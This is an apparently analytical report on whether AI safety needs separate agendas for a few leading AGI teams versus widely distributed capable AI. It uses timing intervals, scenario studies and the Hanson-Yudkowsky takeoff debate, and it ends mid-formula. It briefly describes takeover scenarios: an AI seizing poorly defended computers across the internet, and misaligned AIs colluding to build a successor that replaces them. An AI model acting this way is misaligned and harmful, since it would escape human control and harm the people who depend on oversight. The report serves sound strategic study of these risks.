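# Whether AI safety needs separate research agendas for a few leading AGI teams and for widely distributed capable AI

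## The two situations and the question they raise

AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it acts against its makers' wishes. Much of the work concerns technology that doesn't exist yet, so it depends partly on guesses about who will have that technology and what everyone else will have by then. Different guesses can lead researchers to work on quite different problems.

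Suppose a company finishes training a system that can do nearly everything the company's scientists can do. During testing, the system works out how to shut down a national power grid. One rival is perhaps a few months behind. Everyone else, including the grid's operators, has only software that drafts letters and sorts photographs. A safety researcher in this world needs to reach only the staff of two companies and some officials. She would want to know whether the system follows instructions when nobody is watching it, whether a thief could copy it, and who inside the company may give it orders. The grid's operators can do little to help her because their AI is too weak to be useful on the problem.

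Now suppose that hospitals, shipping firms, police forces and extortion gangs have spent five years running AI systems good enough to design drugs and repair insecure software. None of these systems matches people at everything. Then a laboratory builds one that does. By this time, the power grid's operators have had years to search their own code for weaknesses, mostly with AI. A safety researcher could not visit everyone who has capable AI, so she might study whether defenders repair flaws faster than gangs find them, or what happens when thousands of systems with different owners start trading with one another. Unlike in the first situation, many people already have capable AI that they could use to contain the new system.

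### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do, though the term has never had a settled definition. In August 2017, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with the long-term effects of new technologies, held a meeting on AGI. The organisers proposed to start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect far better than people in nearly every domain. *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann's (2017) white paper on the meeting, records that some participants objected that AGI and superintelligence are different things. Others held that civilisation as a whole, people and machines together, is already the relevant superintelligence. Matching people requires less capability than far exceeding them, and a system could match them without being able to threaten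 the world.

A second term is therefore useful. *Dangerous AGI* is AGI capable enough to cause a global catastrophe if it is misused or acts against its makers' wishes. That threshold depends partly on the surroundings, since a system that could black out a continent in the first scene might fail against the better-defended grid in the second. *Valuable AI* falls below the threshold but still gives its holder large economic, scientific or defensive benefits. The drug-designing and code-repairing systems of the second scene qualify as valuable AI, unlike the letter-drafting software of the first.

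With these terms, the two scenes can be defined by the order of events. In the *concentrated situation*, one or a few teams hold dangerous AGI before other actors have valuable AI. In the *distributed situation*, many actors hold valuable AI before any team has dangerous AGI. Neither definition requires that power stay where it was when the dangerous system arrived.

*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment addresses only part of the danger, because even a perfectly aligned system would help an extortion gang that used it to commit extortion. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. Publishing the parameters is one of the most obvious ways for capable AI to reach many actors, and it removes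 some of the developer's control. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) notes in its summary of the February 2026 International AI Safety Report that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

### What would make two agendas separate

A research agenda is a set of questions ranked by priority, with people and money assigned to them. Many documents contain only the questions. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of a 2015 workshop, is by its own description an inclusive, unranked collection. Such a list can be very useful to someone choosing a project, but a funder who runs short of money cannot tell from it what to drop.

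Two agendas can be separate in any of three senses, and people who disagree about whether AI safety needs separate agendas may simply mean different things by "separate".

The two agendas can differ in their questions. An agenda for the concentrated situation might give top priority to checking what a single very capable system is really trying to do, while one for the distributed situation might start with the behaviour of many systems owned by rivals. Anyone arguing for separate agendas on this basis has to show that the questions, or at least their rankings, differ, while an opponent has to show that most of the important questions rank near the top of both.

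The two agendas can also differ in their staff and budgets, but having different questions does not require this. One institute with one budget can study two sets of questions, as a university hospital studies both heart disease and cancer. Two teams with separate funding might also work on the same questions because a funder wants independent attempts. Dividing people and money therefore needs a further reason, perhaps that the work calls for different skills or that one set of questions would otherwise crowd out the other.

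Finally, the agendas can differ in the condition that triggers them. A government might prepare a plan to use only if one laboratory pulls far ahead. Keeping such a plan ready takes few resources, but the plan is useful only if someone can recognise the condition when it arrives and enough time then remains to do the work. If the research takes ten years and the signal comes two years before the danger, research that starts at the signal will finish too late.

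### How the question arose

The 2017 meeting discussed the question before it had taken a definite form. Its twenty-two participants included staff of OpenAI, Google Brain, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Among other things, they discussed whether the world would be safer with several developers in the running for AGI or with only one that could realistically reach it. Duettmann calls these worlds *multipolar* and *unipolar*. Other writers use the same terms to describe who holds decisive power after advanced AI arrives. Grace (2015), announcing the AI Impacts workshop, described multipolar scenarios as futures in which many similarly influential agents persist and no single winner takes everything. The number of developers in the race doesn't settle who will hold power afterwards. A race among five laboratories may end with one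 of them in charge, and a lone front-runner may share or lose what it has built. The terms are better suited to describing the distribution of power after advanced AI arrives.

On the side of several developers, participants pointed to the history of totalitarian regimes. Concentrated power invites corruption, and a system of checks and balances is safer than trust in a small elite. The white paper gives a reply as well: how much control a ruler *could* exert is a separate matter from what the ruler enforces, and one can at least imagine an all-powerful regime that forbids violence and otherwise does very little. (One can imagine it. Whether anybody should count on it is another matter, and the historical examples were about exactly that.)

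The argument against having several developers is that each has a reason to cheat on any agreement, so peace among them may last only if defence stays stronger than offence throughout technical development. Suppose instead that one developer occasionally gains a brief advantage in offensive technology before the others neutralise it. Because the developers have conflicting goals and each knows that a rival will probably gain the next advantage, each has a strong incentive to attack while it is ahead. Even if nobody attacks, all of them must spend resources on defences or on the ability to strike back.

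A single developer with a comfortable lead could escape this pressure and slow down to concentrate on safety, whereas competitors in a close race would be tempted to cut corners to finish first. Keeping that lead would be difficult, because other powers would have good reason to threaten the leader by other means, including nuclear weapons. If they could do so effectively, the world would hardly be unipolar.

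The meeting reached no consensus on which world was preferable, and Duettmann describes her own account of the arguments as a primitive outline. The account records what a small group of well-informed people found worth saying in one day, and it contains no votes or data. It is useful here because nearly every argument in it rests on a question researchers could investigate, such as whether AI favours attackers or defenders, or whether a developer with a lead would use it to work on safety. Some of these questions would matter more in one situation than in the other.

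Computer security was the sharpest example. The white paper treats better security as an urgent need, both as a precondition for reliable AGI and as protection for everything else that runs on software. But it also records the counterargument that a leading developer might use cyberattacks to slow the runners-up, gain time for safety work, and avoid a shooting war. Better security would make such attacks harder. Some participants answered that a leader who hacks its rivals could destabilise everything, and again the group did not agree. The counterargument looks weak next to the case for security, since the same vulnerabilities would let a rival steal or sabotage the leader's system. Still, it shows how the value of research that seems useful everywhere might depend on the number of contenders and the distance between them.

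### Robust work, and a different picture of arrival

In the white paper, participants' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 0 to 80 years. (Those who answered zero thought that civilisation was already superintelligent or that some primitive AGI already existed.) Because the estimates vary so widely, Duettmann writes, safety approaches should be robust across many possible arrival dates, and approaches that help against a broad range of risks are preferable to those aimed at one. However, she adds that at the margin it makes sense to move effort toward work that would matter if AGI came soon, because that work would be the most urgent, and especially toward work that would also help if AGI came late.

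This argument supports a shared agenda weighted toward one case. But it concerns when AGI arrives, and a research programme that holds up equally well for 2030 and 2060 might still rest on the assumption that one laboratory builds AGI alone. Applying the argument to how widely AI is distributed requires a further step, which the white paper does not take.

Robust work did not exist for every problem, including the question of when AGI would arrive. The participants discussed safety strategies that contradicted one another, one of which was to build AGI quickly. If AGI came later, hardware would be more powerful, and the system might improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene. The world also remains exposed as long as anybody who can build AGI may release it. A careful group could end that exposure by quickly building a minimal system, just strong enough to prevent a takeover by a hostile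 party or a hostile AI. The white paper's conclusion connects speed to the number of actors, since moving fast would exploit the advantage that a few already had before more joined the race. Most of the risk would then come when the group switched its system on.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the opposite strategy. He observed that AI advances through research and development spread over many teams, and that people can automate research tasks piece by piece. Developers would then get better and better AI *services*, systems that each perform a bounded task, without building one autonomous agent that can do everything. If the services could do whatever a customer wanted, an AGI agent would add little. AGI would therefore probably come late, when high-level AI was already abundant, and people could use that AI to help manage AGI. Duettmann remarks that most writers had instead pictured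 an AGI agent that commands a dominant share of the world's intelligent resources. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) set out the full argument two years later.

The plan for a minimal protective system needs a small group in the lead, and each additional competitor makes the plan harder to carry out. Drexler's plan needs capable AI to exist well before AGI, and would benefit if the people who must defend themselves had that AI. A researcher who helps the first plan by hastening AGI may shorten the period the second depends on. Calling for robust work cannot settle which plan is better, because the two plans imply opposite recommendations about pace.

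The white paper also reports a disagreement that bears on whether plans can wait. Some researchers believed that much technical safety work could be done only close to the arrival of AGI, because it depends on the kind of system people build. If they were right, the most useful step beforehand was to secure agreements that would allow more time for this work at the end. Others disputed the premise.

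That line of thought shaped the 2018 meeting. In the survey to choose its theme, 72% of respondents voted for coordination on the path to AGI, especially among the great powers. The resulting white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, deals largely with China and the United States, military strategy and private developers. It contains evidence both for a future with a few leading teams and for one with widely distributed AI. A survey by the researcher Seth Baum had found 45 projects seeking to build AGI, of which OpenAI and DeepMind were the two major ones with that stated goal. But in comparing AI with nuclear weapons, Duettmann and colleagues point out that the costs of AI development were falling and that developers shared many models openly, though they admit that nobody knew what AGI would cost. The paper gives little attention to whether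 research should divide along these lines.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, raises the question more directly. It argues that safety research has concentrated on individual systems because it assumes that AGI will arrive as a single entity. It proposes a separate framework for the case in which general capability first appears in groups of cooperating agents, each of them short of AGI. The paper's distinction is about how many systems make up the AGI, whereas the distributed situation is about how many actors hold valuable AI. One company could own every agent in the group. But the paper similarly argues that a different way for AGI to arrive calls for different research.

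The question is whether that inference holds for both the concentrated and the distributed situation. Since nobody can be certain which of them will come about, should AI safety have a separate research agenda for each, or a single agenda built mainly on *shared research*, meaning work that is useful in both? The answer depends on whether different questions should take priority in the two situations, whether those questions need their own people and money, and whether anyone could recognise which situation is arising early enough for a plan that waits for that knowledge to be useful.

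## How to tell the two situations apart

The concentrated and distributed situations differ in whether the first dangerous AGI arrives before or after valuable AI spreads to many actors. Dating both events makes this difference measurable, at least in principle. A great deal also depends on how long the first builders of dangerous AGI remain almost the only ones who have it, so a third date is needed to mark when that period ends.

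Pick a number m that will count as "many", for example 50. Let T1(D) be the date when the first team reaches dangerous AGI, Tm(V) the date when the m-th actor has valuable AI, and Tm(D) the date when the m-th actor has dangerous AGI. Two intervals follow:

*Preparation time:* H = T1(D) − Tm(V)

*Spread time:* W = Tm(D) − T1(D)

This notation is specific to this report. H is the time from when valuable AI becomes widespread to when anyone first has dangerous AGI. It is positive in the distributed situation and negative in the concentrated one. W is the time from the first dangerous AGI until dangerous AGI is common. If m is 2, W is the front-runner's lead when it reaches dangerous AGI.

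H and W are not fully independent. An actor with dangerous AGI can use it for anything that valuable AI does, so it makes sense to count that actor as having valuable AI too. Fifty actors therefore cannot have dangerous AGI before fifty have valuable AI, and Tm(D) can never be earlier than Tm(V). Adding the two intervals gives

H + W = Tm(D) − Tm(V) ≥ 0.

A strongly negative H rules out a short W. For example, if dangerous AGI arrives three years before valuable AI is widespread (H = −3), it must take at least three years to become widespread itself (W ≥ 3).

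### Four cases

The table gives one invented example for each combination of H and W. In every example, m is 50, years run from an arbitrary starting point, and W counts as long if it exceeds one year. Only two or three teams have dangerous AGI until shortly before the fiftieth actor gets it.

| Case | 50th actor has valuable AI | First dangerous AGI | 50th actor has dangerous AGI | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
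| Distributed, quick spread (H positive, W short) | Year 2 | Year 8 | Year 8.5 | +6 years | 6 months |
| Mixed (H positive, W long) | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | +3 years | 5 years |
| Concentrated, slow spread (H negative, W long) | Year 7 | Year 4 | Year 12 | −3 years | 8 years |
| Concentrated, quick spread (H negative, W short) | Year 4.25 | Year 4 | Year 4.75 | −3 months | 9 months |

The one-year cutoff between short and long is arbitrary. A better cutoff would be the time it takes to do something useful, such as properly testing the first dangerous system or fixing the software it could attack.

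When H is positive and W is short, fifty actors work with valuable AI for six years, and then dangerous AGI reaches fifty actors within six months of its first appearance. Its first builders have little time to study it before others have it, so most of the protection has to come from what hospitals, banks and grid operators did in the previous six years.

A negative H with a long W describes the company whose system could shut down a national grid while the grid's operators had only software for drafting letters. A few teams hold dangerous AGI for most of eight years. For the first three of those years, most outsiders are too poorly equipped to help or to compete. Valuable AI reaches the fiftieth actor in year 7. From then until about year 12, many actors hold valuable AI while a few hold dangerous AGI. A concentrated situation can turn into something like the mixed case even if nothing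 changes among the leading teams.

Everyone has the least time when H is negative and W is short. The first team has nine months before systems like its own become common. Outsiders get only six months between the spread of valuable AI and the spread of dangerous AGI, which is hardly enough time to learn what valuable AI can be used for. Theft or deliberate publication of a leading system could produce a case like this.

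### The mixed case

In the mixed case, fifty actors have had valuable AI for three years when the first team builds dangerous AGI, and a few teams then keep it to themselves for most of five years. By definition, this is a distributed situation because H is positive. But, as in the concentrated situation, somebody still has to check a few very capable systems and the people who control them. Meanwhile, outsiders have tools that could help them check the leaders' claims and harden their own software. Neither named situation fully describes this case, because their definitions depend only on the sign of H and ignore W, which makes the difference here.

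The mixed case may be closer to the default than to an exception. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures written for civil servants, the market for the most advanced AI is expected to stay highly concentrated toward 2030, while many capabilities behind the frontier become commodities and widely available models are put to more and more uses. That judgement comes from desk research and expert workshops, and the report does not estimate how likely any of its scenarios is. A concentrated market also becomes the mixed case only if one of the leading systems is dangerous AGI. Still, it is easy to imagine a few suppliers at the frontier and many users of less advanced models, and a choice between "concentrated" and "distributed" does not describe that combination well.

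The sign of H depends on which of the two events happens first. If fifty actors have valuable AI before anyone has dangerous AGI, H is positive, but its length remains unknown until dangerous AGI arrives. W will be unknown for longer, so researchers could rule out a negative H and still be unable to tell whether to expect the mixed case or a quick spread. They could also be wrong about when dangerous AGI arrived, because a team might keep it secret while outsiders believed they still had time to prepare.

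### What to count

Whether a situation looks distributed or concentrated depends on the choice of m. Suppose the fifth actor gets valuable AI in year 1, the fiftieth in year 4 and the thousandth in year 9, while the first dangerous AGI appears in year 6. H is five years with m at 5 and two years with m at 50, so the situation looks distributed. With m at 1,000, H is minus three years, and the same situation looks concentrated.

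In general, raising m can postpone Tm(V) and Tm(D) but never bring them forward, so H shrinks or stays the same and W grows or stays the same. Anyone who wants to show that AI is concentrated can do so by choosing a large enough m.

The choice of m should therefore depend on the problem. If 200 grid operators must each repair their own code, 200 is a sensible number, and an average across the world's companies is irrelevant. For an agreement among developers to slow down, m might be 4. It also helps to calculate the intervals for more than one m. In the example above, H is negative at m = 1,000, but fifty actors had valuable AI two years before the first dangerous AGI. The example therefore doesn't fit the concentrated situation, which requires that actors outside the leading teams lack valuable AI. Showing that a situation is concentrated requires a negative H for an m only slightly larger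 than the number of leading teams. Similarly, a W of five years at m = 50 doesn't show that only a few actors have dangerous AGI, because forty-nine could have it within the first month.

The danger threshold can change the answer just as easily. Say that fifty actors have valuable AI in year 5. A system that could black out a poorly defended grid appears in year 4, and one that could do the same to a well-defended grid appears in year 9. H is minus one year by the lower threshold and plus four by the higher. (The effect on W can go either way, because a higher threshold delays the followers as well as the leader.)

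Better defences raise the danger threshold, so the early spread of valuable AI can give defenders more time to prepare if they use it well. But attackers have valuable AI too, and a hospital that hands its scheduling to AI gives them something new to attack, so the danger threshold could also fall. By contrast, setting a higher threshold for what counts as valuable AI shortens H, because Tm(V) comes later.

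Whether AI is widely distributed also depends on whether the actors counted are developers, users or states. In "Big AI", a scenario from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, five American firms dominate the development of AI agents. Chinese firms are more than a year behind, and Europe struggles to build a serious competitor. Yet desk workers across industries use the five firms' agents every day. With m at 20, valuable AI is widespread among users but not among developers, and the leading developers are all from one state, the United States.

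The choice matters in one of the story's two endings, where the American firms still operating in Europe hint that they may leave if regulators don't give way. The European Commission refuses, and within weeks the firms begin pausing their services. European businesses had been *using* valuable AI without controlling it, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital services running. Tm(V) records only when the m-th actor first gets valuable AI, so it doesn't reflect a later loss of access.

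For some purposes, it is enough that an actor can use a system. A bank that has spent three years repairing its code with a rented system keeps the repairs even if the supplier withdraws the system. Somebody who expects to need AI during an emergency should count only actors who could keep running it against the supplier's wishes. Counting states makes most sense for questions about treaties and war, where a government may be able to take over a company's system without the company's consent. If dangerous AGI emerged from the combined work of agents with different owners, T1(D) might not belong to any one team.

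### Speed, power and openness

People often discuss concentration together with the speed of AI progress, the distribution of power afterwards and the open release of models. These three factors influence H and W, but none of them determines whether a situation is concentrated or distributed.

The Centre for Future Generations tried to separate the speed of AI progress from the concentration of AI development. Its scenarios, each with two endings, differ in whether automated AI research brings rapid gains or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. In "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits and remains useful but narrow. In "Big AI", progress is gradual and a few firms dominate. In "Diplomacy", governments cooperate after alarming incidents, while in "Arms race" the United States and China each pull their leading companies into a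 secret national project. In "Take-off", AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates beyond what people can follow.

The Centre for Future Generations developed its stories from 25 factors, which it reduced to nine yes-or-no questions chosen to be as causally independent as possible. The researchers discarded those of the 512 possible combinations of answers that they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They grouped the rest into stories, which they revised with comments from outside experts. One question is whether any developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Another is whether the trained parameters of at least one model built with more than 10²⁷ computing operations are public. The researchers treat a sudden take-off, in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, as a separate factor from these nine.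 *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, similarly separates the speed of take-off, which it treats as a technical matter, from the identity of the developers, which it treats as part of the conditions for deployment.

The separation is less clean in the finished scenarios. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* on a chart of speed against concentration, and they acknowledge that neither axis is precisely defined. The Centre also declined to assign likelihoods, so the scenarios can't be used to predict which future to expect, and a coherent story may still be impossible. The scenarios are more useful as examples, since a single plausible story in which one thing occurs without another is enough to show that the two are different.

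*Speed* is the easiest of the three to confuse with concentration, because rapid progress leaves followers less time before the leader reaches the danger threshold. To see what else matters, let T1(V) be the date when the first actor has valuable AI. Then

H = [T1(D) − T1(V)] − [Tm(V) − T1(V)].

The first bracket is the time the field takes to get from valuable AI to dangerous AGI. The second is the time valuable AI takes to spread from its first holder to the m-th. H is positive when the second time is shorter than the first. If the field takes ten years to reach dangerous AGI and valuable AI takes twelve to spread, H is minus two years even though progress is slow. If the field takes one year and the spread takes three months, H is plus nine months even though progress is fast.

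"Take-off" is an example of rapid progress with a positive H. In the story, the top three American companies have released capable, widely used agents by the end of 2025. By the summer of 2028, the leading company, FrontierAI, is running a far stronger system called Pantheon internally, which it releases in November. Two months later, a Chinese competitor releases three versions of a system called Sage and publishes the parameters of two of them. A terrorist group uses one of the published versions to plan an attack with an engineered virus, and only quick action by intelligence agencies and governments prevents an epidemic. It seems fair to call that version dangerous. H, from the end of 2025 to Pantheon's internal use, is about two and a half years. W, from Pantheon's internal use to the publication of the Sage models, is about half a year. In "Big AI", progress is slower and a much smaller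 group of developers is in control.

But "Big AI" also shows a limit of the Centre's second dimension, which concerns who *develops* advanced AI, whereas H depends on who *has* valuable AI. The Centre lists widespread use, defined as more than a billion people a week, but treats it as a consequence of other factors and leaves it out of the nine. A scenario can therefore count as centralised even if nearly everyone in it has a capable assistant. Whether that situation is also distributed depends on whether users count as having AI.

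A distributed situation can still have a *unipolar* outcome, with a single winner. One ending of "Take-off" is an extreme case. Many AI systems with different goals operate throughout the world, and most of them turn out to have been misaligned. They avoid open conflict because they fear destroying one another, and eventually agree to build a single successor that pursues a weighted compromise among their aims. The successor takes over their resources and replaces them. Valuable AI was widespread years before any of this, so H was positive even though the outcome was unipolar.

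For the reverse case, suppose one laboratory builds dangerous AGI while everyone else has only weak software. Within a month, thieves copy the system and sell it to a dozen governments, none of which can dominate the others. The result is multipolar in Grace's sense. But with m set to 12, H is minus one month and W is one month, because the stolen system gives the twelfth actor valuable AI and dangerous AGI on the same day. Whether the laboratory could have used its month to secure power permanently depends on how much advantage a one-month lead gives.

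"Arms race" has an example that is harder to classify. In one ending, the American and Chinese state projects reach a standoff, the European Union gains its own advanced AI in return for monitoring the truce, and the three blocs balance one another. A few states control the strongest systems, and power remains divided. However, companies in the story have been automating desk work with capable agents since 2026, so only the most advanced AI is concentrated.

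AI can spread without *open release*. A company can keep its parameters secret and sell cheap access to millions of customers, which makes H positive if access counts. Conversely, if a published model needs a kind of data centre that only three organisations own, only those three can use it, even though anyone may download it. A release can also give many people a capable system without giving them the leader's best one. In "Take-off", FrontierAI publishes a model that it describes as AGI, and the public doesn't know that the model is already five months out of date.

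The Government Office for Science uses a single five-point scale for openness, the number of leading developers and the public's access to their systems. At one end, a few companies monopolise development, closed models far outperform open ones and high costs keep the public out. At the other, many companies and countries compete, open models are about as good as closed ones and everyone can afford the best. These factors may well tend to move together, but a world in which three firms build closed models and sell them cheaply to everyone, which is close to the mixed case, has no obvious place on the scale.

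The Centre for Future Generations treats openness as a separate question, but its choice of scenarios limits what readers can learn about it. The researchers left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. They explain that they did this because misuse matters more for policy planning and they wanted a manageable number of scenarios, and they don't claim that the omitted futures are unlikely. The remaining scenarios are therefore not evidence that open release usually leads to misuse.

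## What makes a lead large or small

Both intervals depend on how far the front-runner is ahead. Dangerous AGI won't stay with one team for long if followers are only a few weeks behind, but if they trail by ten years, most of the world may still lack valuable AI when dangerous AGI appears. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing about how far ahead a single AI project could get. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange with later material, including the transcript of a 2011 live debate.

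### Large insights or small ones

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and that plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

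Yudkowsky thought AI would be different, because a system that did AI research could improve the researcher as well as the tools. His case for one project pulling far ahead has four premises:

1. A few powerful insights into how to build a thinking system remain undiscovered, so one team can have an insight that the others lack.
2. A system built on such an insight becomes able to do AI research, including research on itself.
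3. Each improvement helps it find the next, and returns don't diminish much until the system is far beyond human ability.
4. The improvements stay inside the project.

Yudkowsky called the result "FOOM". His definition, quoted in the later comparison *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, has the jump taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Elsewhere in the debate, he allowed that a two-year jump would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

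Yudkowsky's evidence for powerful insights was that humans and chimpanzees differ little in brain anatomy but enormously in what they can do. He called this only a light suggestion, since the two lineages had been separate long enough for many adaptations to accumulate. Hanson thought culture could explain the gap, because language let humans pass on what they learned. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, so a small change could have had large effects without a leap in brain design.

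Yudkowsky also described how an AI might speed up without any new insight. In his example, a system running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and gets ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the planned work takes five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement runs on the larger pool of machines.

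Hanson's reply drew on the economics of innovation, where most value comes from many small improvements, and ideas of very wide scope are rare and need many supporting ones. He counted three events that had suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate of the world's capacities: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, the gains were spread more equally than before, which he attributed to better ways of sharing innovations. Three cases are not many, as Hanson acknowledged when he called them a useful but weak guide. Yudkowsky doubted that they were the right cases at all, because none of them involved a mind redesigning itself. (At the 2011 debate, the audience moved from 45–40 in Yudkowsky's favour to 33–32 in Hanson's. Hanson remarked that contrarians usually win such votes.)

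Robin Hanson accepted that AI could make the whole world's economy grow very quickly and disputed only that the growth would happen in one place. He also listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between competitors, and Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted them all. The gap widens when earlier wins help a competitor win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share technical standards, and when they need inputs from one another. A larger field brings the best competitor closer to the second best but takes it further from the average. A crowded race could therefore leave the leader with a small lead over its nearest rival and a very large one over everyone else.

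The premise that improvements stay inside the project is much less plausible now than when Yudkowsky defended it. He observed that AI programs of the time had such different designs that nobody could transfer what one had learned to another. He added that even if AIs could share their improvements, humans would still be in danger because biological brains couldn't use them. But sharing would weaken the case for one project pulling far ahead, and it has become much easier. Nearly all leading language models are variants of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and anyone can build on an open-weight model. Yudkowsky also predicted that a machine able to do biological research as people do would have to be able to learn many other jobs, and he doubted that AI would arrive as a population of specialists trading skills. Today's general-purpose models look more like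 what he predicted. One can accept Hanson's account of how improvements spread and still think that a single system will do most kinds of work.

### What self-improvement does to a lead

Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of self-improvement with bond interest. If an investor spends the interest, total returns grow linearly, y = mt. If the investor uses it to buy more bonds, the growth rate depends on the total so far, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially. Human researchers, whose brains stay the same, already produce roughly exponential progress in computing, so Yudkowsky argued that progress should be faster than exponential once computers do the research. He expected the process to either stall or accelerate rapidly, because he thought it very unlikely that diminishing returns would be exactly strong enough to produce gradual growth.

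A slightly more general equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dy/dt = my^p

Here y is capability and p measures how strongly capability speeds up further progress. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes one year, and a follower is on the same curve six months behind the leader.

| p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Leader's capability relative to the follower's at that point |
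|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 13.9 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 1.4 times |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | 1.9 times |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 32 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 years | 257 times |

The middle range of p, where capability grows gradually, is wider than Yudkowsky suggested. When p is between 0.9 and 1.1, a thousandfold gain takes seven to fourteen years. At 1.1, the equation eventually gives infinite capability, but other limits would intervene first.

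The follower is six months behind in every row. Self-improvement alone makes each month of the lead a bigger advantage, but it doesn't lengthen the lead, because the follower gets the same acceleration six months later. For the lead to grow, the follower must improve more slowly than the leader did at the same stage, perhaps because it has fewer computers or worse methods, or because the leader is sabotaging it. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario, which seizes the world's poorly defended computers, would lengthen its lead this way, since it could then defend those computers against a second AI.

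Evidence of strong feedback, with p well above 1, would be doubling times that keep getting shorter after allowing for growth in staff and computing budgets, since more money can also speed up progress. Hanson insisted during the debate that the feedback loop had to be much stronger than everything that dampens it. The share of research that AI performs is a poor guide to the strength of that loop. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill 80 of them and does those tasks ten times as fast. The project now takes 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could make it only five times as fast, because people would still need 20 days for the rest, and a one-off gain in speed need not lead to another.

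Feedback of this kind might not favour the leader either. A company that sells the coding system its own researchers use also speeds up its rivals, so its advantage comes from the versions it has not yet released.

### Useful systems before the general one

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, later took up the case for small leads. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as now carrying the "gradualist torch". In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of AGI first. That version would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the full version. When AGI arrived, its owner would therefore face rivals with systems nearly as good.

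According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano gave the chimpanzee argument some weight but thought it left out optimisation for performance. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, so a modest change in what it selected for could bring a huge gain. AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so they are less likely to miss such a gain.

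Christiano proposed a testable definition of "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts used this test to look for precedents in economic history. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve growth several times faster than the world economy has seen in recent decades.

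World output can hide gradual progress, though. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this with an AI sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy. If the rest of the economy stays at 100 while AI output starts at 0.1 and rises tenfold each year, total output goes from 100.1 to 101, 110, 200 and then 1,100. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but the first year in which total output doubles begins before any four-year doubling is complete, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

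Gradual progress doesn't necessarily lead to a distributed situation. A hospital or grid operator needs time to buy AI, learn what it can do and repair its systems. If weaker AI becomes worth buying only a year before dangerous AGI appears, these organizations will have little time to prepare, even if technical progress is smooth. Smooth progress could also happen entirely inside one company. Christiano's argument makes it likely that valuable AI will exist before dangerous AGI, but H is positive only if that AI also spreads to many actors.

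In his account of AI services, Drexler expected developers to automate research, design, medicine and programming task by task. If they do, they will earn most of the available value before anyone combines these abilities into an independent agent, and the owner of the first general agent will gain little that rivals can't already buy.

Yudkowsky objected by comparing a machine with human-like skill in only one demanding field to a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. If he is right, a service good enough to do original biology already contains most of a general agent, and the world could have excellent services without AGI for only a short time. Drexler's strongest reply is that broad knowledge doesn't make a system an agent. A model can answer questions in every field while people decide which tasks it performs and when it stops. But once customers pay for systems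 that pursue goals for weeks without supervision, developers have a commercial reason to supply the agent that Drexler thought would add little.

### How capability reaches followers

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls over time as chips improve and developers find more efficient ways to train models. As a result, more actors can afford a given capability, and every actor can afford a more capable system than before (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). The best-funded developers can therefore still reach new capabilities first.

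An invented example makes the two consequences easier to see. A leader spends $900 million on training a model and a follower spends $100 million, while the cost of any given performance falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, the follower can afford a model as good as the leader's present one. By then, the leader's budget buys nine times as much effective computing as it does now. If both budgets stay constant, the follower remains two years behind. In general, the lag in years is

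log R / log g,

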